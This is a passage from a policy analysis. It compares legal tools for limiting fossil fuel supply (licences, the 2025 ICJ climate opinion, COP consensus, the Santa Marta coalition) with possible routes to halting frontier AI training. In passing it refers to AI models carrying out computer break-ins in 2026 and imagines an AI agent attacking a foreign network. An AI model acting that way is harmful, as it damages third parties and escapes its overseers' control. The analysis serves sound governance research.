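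The Abilene campus that OpenAI uses was already well advanced when the pause began. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the campus's last two buildings started operating around 1 November, though Oracle, which runs the site, has not confirmed this. Kern also describes a gas plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid.

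Officials in both states acted because they were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and blackouts, not about what the models might do. A regulator who refused a permit because the site might train a dangerous model would probably lose in court unless the legislature had first made that a legal ground for refusal.

### Staff and algorithms

Nobody owns AI researchers, and California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Governments can refuse visas to foreign researchers, but this may only send them to a rival country.

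The American chip rules of October 2022 required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some American engineers stopped work in China almost immediately. A government that halted frontier AI training could make similar rules to keep its citizens from joining projects abroad, though it would first have to find out who was working on them.

Algorithms are the hardest input to control, because developers soon pick up each other's methods and American export controls exempt published research. Other fields have stronger laws. Information about designing nuclear weapons is legally secret in the United States from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can then ask for compensation. Extending such rules to machine learning would raise serious free speech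 objections, and developers never file patent applications for most AI methods.

### The closest equivalent to a licence

Refusing an oil licence can stop a project because a company needs the licence before it can start and has no lawful way around it. A good equivalent for AI would also limit frontier training without restricting ordinary use. The table shows what refusing each input could achieve under existing law.

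| Input | Who can refuse | Effect on existing capacity | Can a refusal single out frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Dutch government, under American pressure | None, unless servicing stops too | No |
| Chip fabrication | Governments that subsidise or approve factories | None | Only through conditions |
| Chip design | US government, for exports | None | Roughly, by chip performance |
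| Data centres | State and local governments | None | Only through conditions |
| Electricity | Grid operators and regulators | Possible cut-off in a grid emergency | Only through conditions |
| Staff | Governments that license certain work | Could stop current projects | Yes |
| Algorithms | Hardly anyone | None | In principle |

Of the inputs to frontier AI, a grid connection is legally the closest to an oil concession. A data centre that depends on the grid can't run without one, and a place in the queue doesn't guarantee a connection, much as an application doesn't usually guarantee an oil concession. Texas could refuse a connection without taking anything the company owned. Draft Texas rules would let the state keep 80% of a company's remaining deposit if the company withdraws its project. A 2025 Texas law also requires large users to accept being cut off during an emergency, so public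 control continues after the site opens.

The main weakness of controlling grid connections is that a developer can generate its own electricity or move to another state. Gas turbines need air pollution permits, so a state that controlled both permits and connections could prevent much of this self-generation. In November 2026 Texas controlled only connections, and SpaceX obtained an air permit for a $24 billion data centre project at Starbase. A Dutch export licence is much harder to get around, but it takes effect years before any training run and affects every use of the chips.

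Governments could also create stronger controls over computing power. Until 1964 the US government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country's civilian reactors and leased it to the operators, who also needed a licence to run the reactors. Congress could require a licence for any training run above a compute threshold, or have the government own the largest clusters and rent them out for approved work. Such control would come close to state ownership of the subsoil, but legislators would have to establish it after private companies had already bought the chips.

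### What a halt would owe to private owners

A government would probably owe companies very little compensation for refusing new grid connections or export licences, or for banning large training runs while letting them keep their chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the government could ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating their owners, partly because the owners could still keep the feathers and charge people to see them. Under a training ban, chip owners could still sell inference, which is worth much more than exhibiting feathers.

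Seizing the chips would cost the government far more. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the roughly 860,000 H100s that a site the size of Abilene could run would cost about $27 billion, though used chips would sell for less.

Foreign investors could have a further claim under investment treaties, as Rockhopper did. South Korean companies can bring claims against the United States under the two countries' trade agreement, and Samsung is building a chip factory in Texas. But if either government invokes its essential security under that agreement, the arbitrators must accept the defence. Older treaties often have no such exception. France, a plausible founder of an AI club, has an investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates, which has promised to finance a data-centre campus in France worth €30 to 50 billion. If France banned frontier training after the campus was built, the Emirati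 investors might have a stronger claim than Rockhopper did, because they would already have their permits.

The American treasury has a smaller share of the profits at stake in AI than Norway's has in oil. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so if a halt cost a developer $1 billion in profit, the government would lose about $210 million and the owners $790 million, almost the reverse of the split in Norway. The treasury therefore has less reason to oppose a halt than Norway's does, while the companies and their shareholders have more.

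Governments can reduce these claims by warning investors early. Texas regulators are drafting a standard contract for connecting large data centres to the grid, with public comments due by 14 December 2026. If the legislature allowed it, such a contract could require the operator to accept any later limit on training. A company that had signed it would have little basis for claiming that the limit took away something it had been promised.

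## The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice and the duties of producer states

Permanent sovereignty gives a state the right to refuse drilling, but it leaves open whether a state ever has a duty to refuse. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, came close to that question in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions give the judges' view of the law and are not binding. Climate campaigners still rely heavily on this one, and a campaign against frontier AI scaling might want one too. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general authority to hear cases against it, but neither can veto a request for an opinion.

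### How the question reached the Court

The idea of asking the court for an opinion came from law students at the University of the South Pacific, who began their effort in 2019 and won the support of Vanuatu's government, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. Energy Monitor reported that Vanuatu and 15 supporters sent a draft request to all UN members on 20 February 2023. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March, less than two weeks after the Port Vila Call for a fossil fuel treaty. By then 132 states had co-sponsored the request, according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

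The Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are when a state has caused significant harm. All fourteen judges who sat agreed on the answers. The American Society of International Law counts only four earlier unanimous opinions in the Court's nearly 80 years. The judges probably found it easier to agree because the conclusions are so general.

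### The duty to prevent harm

The central rule predates climate policy. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms in Washington State, and in 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. In 1949 the Court held in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Later judgments turned this principle into a duty to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

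The judges rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, like the smoke from Trail, and not a global process with countless causes. The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already applied the duty to areas outside any state's control. The judges also held that an activity can fall under the duty even if its own effect is insignificant, because the risk comes from all emissions together. A minister's claim that one more drilling licence would add little to global emissions may be true, but it is now a poor legal defence.

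The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm but need not succeed. It must have and enforce laws that cover private companies. It must also seek scientific information about the risk, assess significant projects in advance, and sometimes consult other states. The Court expects more from states with more money and expertise. For climate change, it called the standard "stringent" because science has established the risk beyond dispute.

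Agreed standards, including decisions of the UN climate conferences, can help determine what counts as due diligence, and the judges held that these standards need not be binding. The 2023 Dubai text on transitioning away from fossil fuels could therefore be used against a government in court.

### Licences and private companies

One judge asked participants what duties fall on states where companies produce fossil fuels. Most who replied said that the obligations do not rest only on consumers, and the Court agreed that its inquiry covered both production and consumption.

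Campaigners most often quote paragraph 427, where the court says that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including through producing or subsidising fossil fuels or granting exploration licences, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The wrongful act is the breach of duty, and the judges stressed that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself. A licence would presumably be unlawful only if granting it showed a lack of diligence.

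The Court held that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private drilling, even if the company did not act on the state's behalf.

A state in breach must end the breach, which may mean revoking the measures that caused it. To win compensation, an injured state must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its losses, and the judges accepted that this is harder for climate change than for local pollution. But a state can be in breach without proof of damage. Each state owes the duty to every other state, so an unharmed country could demand that a producer stop, though it could not claim compensation for itself.

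These customary duties also apply to states outside the climate treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and under the Court's reasoning it would now have to show that its policies meet the standard.

### What the Court left open

The Court did not order an end to new oilfields or find any particular state in breach, and its formal conclusions do not mention fossil fuels. A producer state can still argue that it is taking appropriate action, for example by taxing carbon heavily at home, and that one more field is compatible with this. The Court gave no test for deciding such a case comparable to the IEA's cutoff at fields approved by 2021.

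The Court held that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. It added that states' customary duties are the standard for judging whether existing agreements are still adequate or new treaty obligations are needed. This may help the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign more than the Court's words about licences, because a government that refuses even to discuss limits on production would have to explain why the Paris Agreement is enough.

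Judges Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland attached a joint declaration on fossil fuels to the opinion. They argued that the Court should have said more about production, licensing and subsidies, and that protecting the climate requires states to deal with all three. In her own declaration, Cleveland argued that investment treaties, the basis for claims like Rockhopper's, should be read in light of climate duties. These declarations may influence later courts, but they carry only the authority of the judges who wrote them.

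Campaigners tend to describe the opinion in firmer terms than the judges used. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, one of Vanuatu's lawyers in the case, and her colleagues write that "the law is now clear" and that states must protect the climate by regulating production, licensing and subsidies, among other things. Their claim is fair about regulation, since the Court did require states to regulate private operators. But a state can regulate oil production and still expand it, so "no new fields" needs the further argument that no diligent government could approve one now. The judges did not make that argument, though the carbon already in existing fields makes it a strong one, at least against rich producers.

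e-mc2.gr's *Countries must confront fossil fuels head-on in their NDCs*, a piece about the pledges governments make under the Paris Agreement, keeps closer to the Court's wording. It argues that a government that ignores fossil fuels in its pledge while approving new drilling "may" be committing a wrongful act. It also cites a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states must regulate exploration, extraction, transport and processing to protect human rights.

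### The vote of May 2026 and the cases over new fields

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). Some accounts give 21 May, perhaps because it was already the next day in Port Vila. Vanuatu introduced the text for a group of thirteen states, listed in the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). At least six of them have joined the treaty bloc at some point, including Colombia, then still under Petro. The thirteen also included the Netherlands.

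The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Yemen and Liberia voted against, as SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026) reported. The first four produce more than two-fifths of the world's oil. No government had forced a vote on the request for the court's opinion three years earlier, so some governments seem to object more to the opinion than they did to the request.

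Like the opinion, the resolution is not binding. It describes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", according to IISD's *UN initiates follow-up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026), and the Assembly rejected two proposed amendments before the vote. Maastricht University's *Taking the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change a Leap Forward* (2026) notes that the resolution also calls for specific action on energy to meet the 1.5 °C target. Large emitters had already secured a milder text, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026).

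National and regional courts have more direct power over new fields. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by Greenpeace and others about Norwegian exploration licences in the Arctic. It found that Norway had not violated their rights, but held that a government must assess whether a new petroleum project is compatible with its climate obligations before approving it. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, a Norwegian appeals court then overturned several production licences in the North Sea, partly for lack of such an assessment.

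The Hague opinion's influence is hard to judge because judges were already moving this way. The UK Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that planners must consider the emissions from burning the oil a project would produce, and in January 2025 a Scottish court set aside the approval of the Rosebank field on that ground. These rulings leave governments free to do the assessment and approve the field again. Verfassungsblog counts more than 2,300 new extraction projects approved worldwide since 2021, so a rule that only delays a few of them would do little to end expansion.

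### Whether the duty reaches AI training

The Court described a duty to protect the environment, and a dangerous AI model is not pollution, so its older cases are a better starting point. In the Corfu Channel case, mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British destroyers. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court held it responsible because it must have known they were there and gave no warning. A government is in a fairly similar position if it knows that a company on its territory is training a model that could seriously harm people abroad.

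Two newer texts could help. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, though only as a voluntary norm. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted rules on hazardous activities, and the Court cited the commentary to those rules in 2025. The draft covers harm to people and property as well as nature, and its definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is roughly how many researchers would describe the danger from frontier AI.

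However, the draft covers only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences. An AI-designed virus that infected people would probably qualify, but stolen data would not, and an attack on a power grid would be open to dispute. The duty plausibly covers states that host frontier training, but no court has yet applied it to anything similar.

### Foreseeability and evidence

The Court judges risk by the probability and severity of the harm together. After the computer break-ins by AI models in 2026, a host government could hardly claim that another was unforeseeable. It would be harder to show that the harm was significant enough.

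The catastrophe that MIRI fears is severe enough for any legal test, but experts disagree widely about its probability. The Court adopted the view of the UN's law of the sea tribunal that a state fails its duty of diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so certainty is not required. The extinction warning from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, seems to meet that description. A lawyer for Vanuatu could build much of the case from statements that people at the AI companies have already made.

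The host state's resulting duties are less clear. Under the precautionary principle, as the Court cited it, governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. Testing models before release and monitoring large clusters would easily qualify. The American government would argue that MIRI's cap on training is too costly to qualify, and on present evidence it might well win that argument.

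Climate lawyers also had far better evidence than AI lawyers have now. Since 1988 the IPCC has assessed the science for its 195 member governments, whose representatives review each summary line by line. Participants in the case agreed that its reports were the best available science, so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI only in August 2025. The request for the climate opinion came 35 years after the IPCC was founded. An AI request would not need to wait that long, but a judge would want more than a few reports on which experts still disagree.

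Climate treaties also gave the Court a standard for judging what states do. It read the Paris Agreement and later conference decisions as making 1.5 °C the main goal, and it held that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties has probably met most of its customary duties too. AI has no agreed goal that the Court could use to decide how large a training run a diligent state may permit. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on training.

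### Private developers and the standard of diligence

Although nearly all frontier AI developers are private, states' responsibility for them is the easiest problem to solve, because the reasoning that covers an oil company would also cover OpenAI. Under international law, the conduct of any government body counts as the conduct of its country, so a permit from Texas regulators would be an act of the United States. If an American company trained a model in the United Arab Emirates, both governments might have duties, the Emirates as host and the United States because it controls the company and the export of the chips.

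Causation is also easier to establish than it is for climate change, because investigators can often trace an attack to one AI model and its developer, while nobody can trace a flood in Vanuatu to one coal mine. Tracing an attack becomes harder once a developer has published the model's weights, since the harm might come from a copy that someone else modified.

The Court expects diligent states to pass laws and enforce them. The White House accord and the American reviews of new models are voluntary. If the stringent climate standard applied, the United States would probably fall short, particularly because it has the greatest means. China requires companies to register public AI services and assess their security, although these rules mostly concern the content the services provide to users. The stringent standard may not apply to AI, however, because the Court based it on a risk that nobody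 could seriously dispute.

The duty to assess impacts would transfer best to AI. The Court said states should assess particularly significant projects in advance, and it accepted that this can include downstream effects, such as emissions from customers burning the oil. The AI equivalent would require a regulator to ask, before permitting a data centre large enough for frontier training, how large the planned training runs are and what the resulting models might be able to do. As in Norway, the government could still approve the project, but the developer would have had to declare its plans.

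### What a request about AI would need

No government appears to have proposed asking the Court about AI, and the main AI campaigns have focused on lobbying legislators and drafting treaties. A request would need a sponsor with some standing to complain and a majority in the General Assembly. It would also need to concern existing law, because the Court will not invent rules for a subject that governments have left unregulated. A workable question might be what states must do to prevent AI developed in their jurisdiction from causing significant harm to people in other states.

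The General Assembly majority needed to request an opinion on AI might be easier to find than it sounds, because most governments would lose nothing by supporting the request. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France all opposed the request.

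That nuclear opinion is also the best reason for caution. The judges split seven to seven on the main point, and the president's casting vote settled it. They found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The nuclear powers kept their weapons, and in 2014 the Marshall Islands, now in the fossil fuel treaty bloc, tried to sue them for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

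AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to coal in this respect, because the leading states regard it as a matter of national security. The Court's judges divided over nuclear weapons even though those weapons had already destroyed two cities, so the Court might well divide over AI models that do not yet exist. Developers could also cite a vague opinion as proof that no law restricts them.

Time is another problem. The Court took almost 28 months to answer the climate request, so if the Assembly adopted an AI request in 2027, the answer would probably come in 2029. The proceedings might be useful before then, since any government that took part would have to explain in writing what it thinks it owes to people outside its borders. The campaign would probably do best to ask the narrow question of whether a state must assess a very large training run, and notify other states, before the run begins.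 The judges could answer that largely from their existing case law, without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

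## Negotiating by consensus or among willing states

The General Assembly could ask the Court about climate change because the Assembly decides by majority vote. The yearly UN climate talks decide by consensus, and oil producers have used that rule to keep nearly all mention of fossil fuels out of the agreed texts. In April 2026, 57 countries met separately in Santa Marta, Colombia, partly out of frustration with these talks. A campaign against frontier AI scaling would also have to choose between a forum that includes the United States and China and one that can act without them.

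### Fossil fuels in the climate talks, 2021 to 2025

The yearly talks began in 1995, and only two of their outcomes have dealt with moving away from fossil fuels, according to *Climate's coalition of the willing* (Farand, 2026). At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, governments agreed to phase down "unabated" coal power, which comes from plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, they called on each other to contribute to transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems, but neither agreement limits extraction.

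At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai agreement, including Norway and Australia, which earn a great deal from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia and India opposed stronger language, according to Common Dreams (2025). Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said the EU would "under no circumstances" accept the draft. But The Star's *COP30 climate summit deadlocked as EU rejects draft deal* (2025) reported that many of the 80 had privately indicated they would accept a deal without the roadmap. The EU gave way the next day. The final decision affirmed the "United Arab Emirates Consensus", the official name for the Dubai outcome, and did not contain the words "fossil fuels".

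Brazil promised to write a roadmap itself, outside the formal talks, and published it on 3 November 2026. It offers governments policy options but no timeline or phase-out targets. Common Dreams reported that Romain Ioualalen of Oil Change International objected to the roadmap's suggestion that global action to reduce supply could wait until the 2030s. A campaign for supply-side policy could hardly accept that delay, because new fields approved before then would produce for decades.

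### How the consensus rule works

Consensus at the climate talks means that nobody formally objects. The climate convention doesn't require it for most decisions. Rule 42 of the draft rules of procedure would have let governments decide by a two-thirds vote as a "last resort". Before the first conference in 1995, OPEC members, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued against any such vote, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*. Governments have applied the draft rules ever since (UNFCCC), except for Rule 42. Most other UN bodies allow voting in at least some circumstances (Grist).

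A small country's veto is weaker than the consensus rule suggests, unless larger countries object too. Chairs of UN climate talks had overruled objections from OPEC members and Bolivia, but never from a country as powerful as Russia until the 2012 conference in Doha, according to The Moscow Times (2013). After the chair ignored its objections there, Russia held up part of the next round of talks for two weeks.

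Producers seldom need to object in public because the host government writes the main decision after private consultations and removes whatever it expects somebody to block. If the talks fail, producers lose little, while poorer countries lose promises of money. Other governments benefit from Saudi Arabia's resistance without openly resisting themselves. According to CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), Saudi Arabia is not concerned that obstructing the talks might damage its reputation. This is a problem for a campaign that relies on stigma.

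Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed amending the UN climate convention to allow voting. The climate blogger Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that governments put the proposal aside again when COP31 opened on 9 November 2026. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald, *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). That is slightly too pessimistic, since the convention lets three-quarters of the parties voting adopt an amendment as a last resort. But governments would first have to agree to discuss the amendment, and it would bind only those that ratified it.

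### The collapse in Antalya

The first draft of COP31's main decision, published on 16 November, called for an "immediate transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems", according to Paddison and Freedman in *Collapse at COP31 as countries fail to agree*. The Arab Group and Russia rejected it. By 19 November the presidency had removed every mention of fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Verdict*. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP We Need #7* that Bowen later said Saudi Arabia's position had been "these words must be out".

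The final draft, the "Antalya Pact", recalled the Dubai decision without naming its subject. It would have raised electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035, without requiring that the electricity be renewable. It also called for carbon capture on a scale of billions of tonnes, a Saudi demand, according to Exame's *União Europeia diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político* (2026).

On 22 November the EU, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize rejected the pact. The Arab Group, the African Group, China and India accepted it. In all, more than 90 countries objected, according to *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026). COP31 was the first climate conference since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall political decision.

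Hoekstra told reporters that the world was heading past 1.5 °C and that the EU could not tolerate an agreement that did not mention fossil fuels, according to NHPR's *Climate change talks fall apart in final hours over fossil fuels* (2026).

Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, blames the EU for the collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the transition, while many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Citing unnamed sources, they write that the EU claimed that 130 countries supported including a roadmap, and that groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. There are fewer than 200 parties, so the two counts must overlap by at least 30 countries. That can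 happen because negotiating groups speak for members who disagree with them, as Panama did with its group in Antalya.

The treaty campaign also blamed the EU, although three members of its own bloc had rejected the same text. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative accused wealthy countries of using the fossil fuel wording as a "smokescreen" while they blocked progress on money for adaptation and a just transition. It quoted Hoekstra as saying any conversation about new money was "dead in the water". Part of this complaint seems overstated, because Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* reports that governments agreed in Antalya to phase in a just transition mechanism.

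OPEC's secretary general, Al Ghais, defends the producers in *What really happened at COP31?*, pointing out that they accepted the compromise rather than walking out, and that the EU nearly doubled its imports of liquefied natural gas between 2021 and 2025. But the compromise was easier for producers to accept because the host had already removed the wording they objected to.

The accounts describe different stages of the same failure. Producers got the wording removed, and the EU then rejected the resulting text. The EU had given poorer countries little reason to help it fight for the wording. The collapse hurt those countries because the rejected text included the promise to triple adaptation finance.

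The treaty bloc was divided too. Panama, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands refused the pact, while Nepal accepted it, as did Ghana, speaking for the African Group. Negotiating outside the UN would remove the Saudi veto, but the bloc's members would still have to agree on how much money to insist on.

### Santa Marta

The Santa Marta conference of 24 to 29 April 2026 avoided a veto mainly because its organisers did not seek a universal agreement or a binding text. About 400 academics met first, followed by parliamentarians, regional governments and other groups, and ministers met on the last two days.

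The 57 countries represented about a third of world GDP and included producers such as Brazil, Canada and Nigeria. Farand reports that Colombia's environment minister, Irene Vélez, said the hosts had not invited the United States, China or Russia because those three countries had not shown the necessary "spirit".

The conference produced a scientific panel to advise individual governments, and three workstreams.

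- Countries will write national and regional roadmaps for leaving fossil fuels, linked to their pledges under the Paris Agreement.
- They will look for changes to the financial system that would reduce fossil fuel subsidies and help governments that drill to pay their debts.
- Producers and consumers will work together on trade that depends less on fossil fuels.

These are sensible subjects, but no country had to stop anything. Although eighteen governments supported a binding treaty, the conference ended without agreeing to negotiate one. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since published roadmaps, but the treaty campaign's analysis found almost no new policy in them.

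Colombia is withdrawing from the coalition, and Ireland and Tuvalu will host the second conference in July 2027. If the treaty bloc asks for a negotiating mandate there, governments that came to Santa Marta for a discussion will have to take sides. Canada, which is expanding its oil and gas exports, might well prefer more workstreams to a mandate. The Dutch minister who co-hosted the first conference said it should strengthen the UN talks rather than compete with them, so even the hosts may not want a treaty.

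### Four routes to a mandate

A mandate is a formal decision to begin negotiating, which usually settles who takes part and how they decide. In their sixth options paper, Derler and colleagues examine four ways to get one. The judgements in the table are a reconstruction based partly on earlier treaties.

| Route | Who could block it | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | A large minority of states | Every state can take part, and producers can be outvoted | Producers may boycott the talks or weaken the mandate |
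| UN climate convention | Any determined producer | Direct links to the Paris Agreement and its funds | A mandate is very unlikely |
| UN Environment Assembly | In practice, a group of producers | An established environmental forum | Talks can stall on consensus |
| Standalone conference | Only the participants | Speed and a stronger text | Absent producers are not bound |

The General Assembly route worked for the nuclear weapons ban. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations, and delegates adopted the treaty less than seven months later. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. Fossil fuel talks might also win a majority, since 141 states voted to welcome the Court's climate opinion, but many of those states would probably hesitate to vote for limits on production.

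The Environment Assembly launched talks on a plastics treaty in 2022. More than 100 countries came to support limits on plastic production, but oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted them. This dispute over supply-side policy is much like the one over oilfields. After the August 2025 session in Geneva ended in stalemate, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Potential ways forward for the Global Plastics Treaty* suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly or starting a process among willing states.

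The landmine ban is the best precedent for a standalone conference. A UN forum that worked by consensus had failed to agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to a separate process in October 1996. They signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States attended the final negotiations in Oslo, asked for exceptions, and withdrew when it did not get them. A strong text can therefore succeed even if producers attend, provided they have no veto.

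Rafalowicz, the campaign's director, argues that such a treaty affects states outside it through the market as well as through stigma. The market effect was strong for landmines because many former buyers joined the ban. Oil importers could have a similar effect if they joined a fossil fuel treaty, but a bloc with about 1% of world GDP cannot.

A standalone conference therefore suits the campaign best, although it may leave out the large producers. Without them, the treaty would need customers, lenders or suppliers with enough influence to change what those producers do. Rapid Transition Alliance's *How can we get an international agreement to leave fossil fuels*, which summarises work by van Asselt and Newell, predicts that clubs covering particular fuels and groups of countries will come first. Such a club could set limits on one fuel before countries agree on the larger treaty.

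### Where governments discuss AI

The closest equivalent to the climate conferences is a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. AI diplomacy thus began with a much franker description of the danger than the climate talks, which took 28 years to call for a transition away from fossil fuels.

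No AI summit has led to a limit on training. The closest was the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody enforces the promise.

Later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement in Paris in February 2025. At the latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. No country has a veto at these summits, but a host that wants many signatures has much the same reason as a COP president to leave out what the largest countries dislike.

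The UN has two newer bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against but could not block the appointments. The panel will assess research on non-military AI without recommending particular policies. The Assembly also created the dialogue, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It ends in a summary by its chairs, so countries have little to block, as in Santa Marta.

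The Security Council has more power because it can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and no member is known to have proposed one to halt frontier scaling.

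Two days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing suspected the American government, but it would not make either country reduce its AI training. Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

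| Forum | Who can block | Has a halt on scaling been on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Nobody formally, but hosts want broad support | No, though companies made a conditional promise in Seoul |
| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly majority | No, since it cannot prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody, since it takes no binding decisions | Not as a proposal for decision |
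| Security Council | Any of the five permanent members | No known proposal |
| US–China dialogue | Either government | Not in the announced plans |

### An AI conference without the United States and China

Governments that wanted limits could hold their own conference, as Colombia and the Netherlands did in Santa Marta. Without the United States and China, the participants would host only about a tenth of the world's large-cluster computing power, so even if they all halted frontier training, most of it would be unaffected. The countries at Santa Marta, by contrast, had substantial oil and gas production.

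The customers look more promising. If the AI conference attracted countries with a third of world GDP, as Santa Marta did, and a leading developer's revenue followed GDP, those countries would provide a third of its revenue. That is more than the 23% that the buyers' club needed in the simplest example, but less than the 44% it needed if the developer also lost half its other customers by halting. American developers probably earn more at home than GDP suggests, so the real share would be lower. A conference of this size could threaten a developer's growth, but it probably could not make a halt profitable.

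Suppliers would make more difference to a conference of willing states than another twenty customers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all attend, though Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and China would object to its presence and might press other governments to stay away. The conference would matter a great deal if these four agreed to discuss what they would refuse to supply for frontier training, but it would mostly produce reports if they sent only observers.

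Members would also have to consider retaliation. Michael Showalter, an American lawyer quoted by Farand, warns that Trump would probably respond if the Santa Marta countries used trade or financial measures at the expense of the United States. Refusing to supply or buy from American AI companies would provoke him more directly. Members would need to act together and agree beforehand how to share the losses.

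The hosts should invite the United States and China anyway, but under rules that allow decisions by a two-thirds vote. China signed the Bletchley and Paris statements, so it might send at least an observer. The American government would probably refuse, but later administrations could join without reopening the question of who belonged.

The conference could start from the Seoul promise, in which leading developers accepted in principle that some models should not be built, much as climate campaigners have used the Dubai wording. Governments could ask developers to replace their private thresholds with a common one. Governments could also set a temporary compute threshold and work out how inspectors would check both. The United States and China could ignore the result for years, but if a serious accident led them to want a halt, they would have a text to start from and a group of states already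 prepared to help enforce it.
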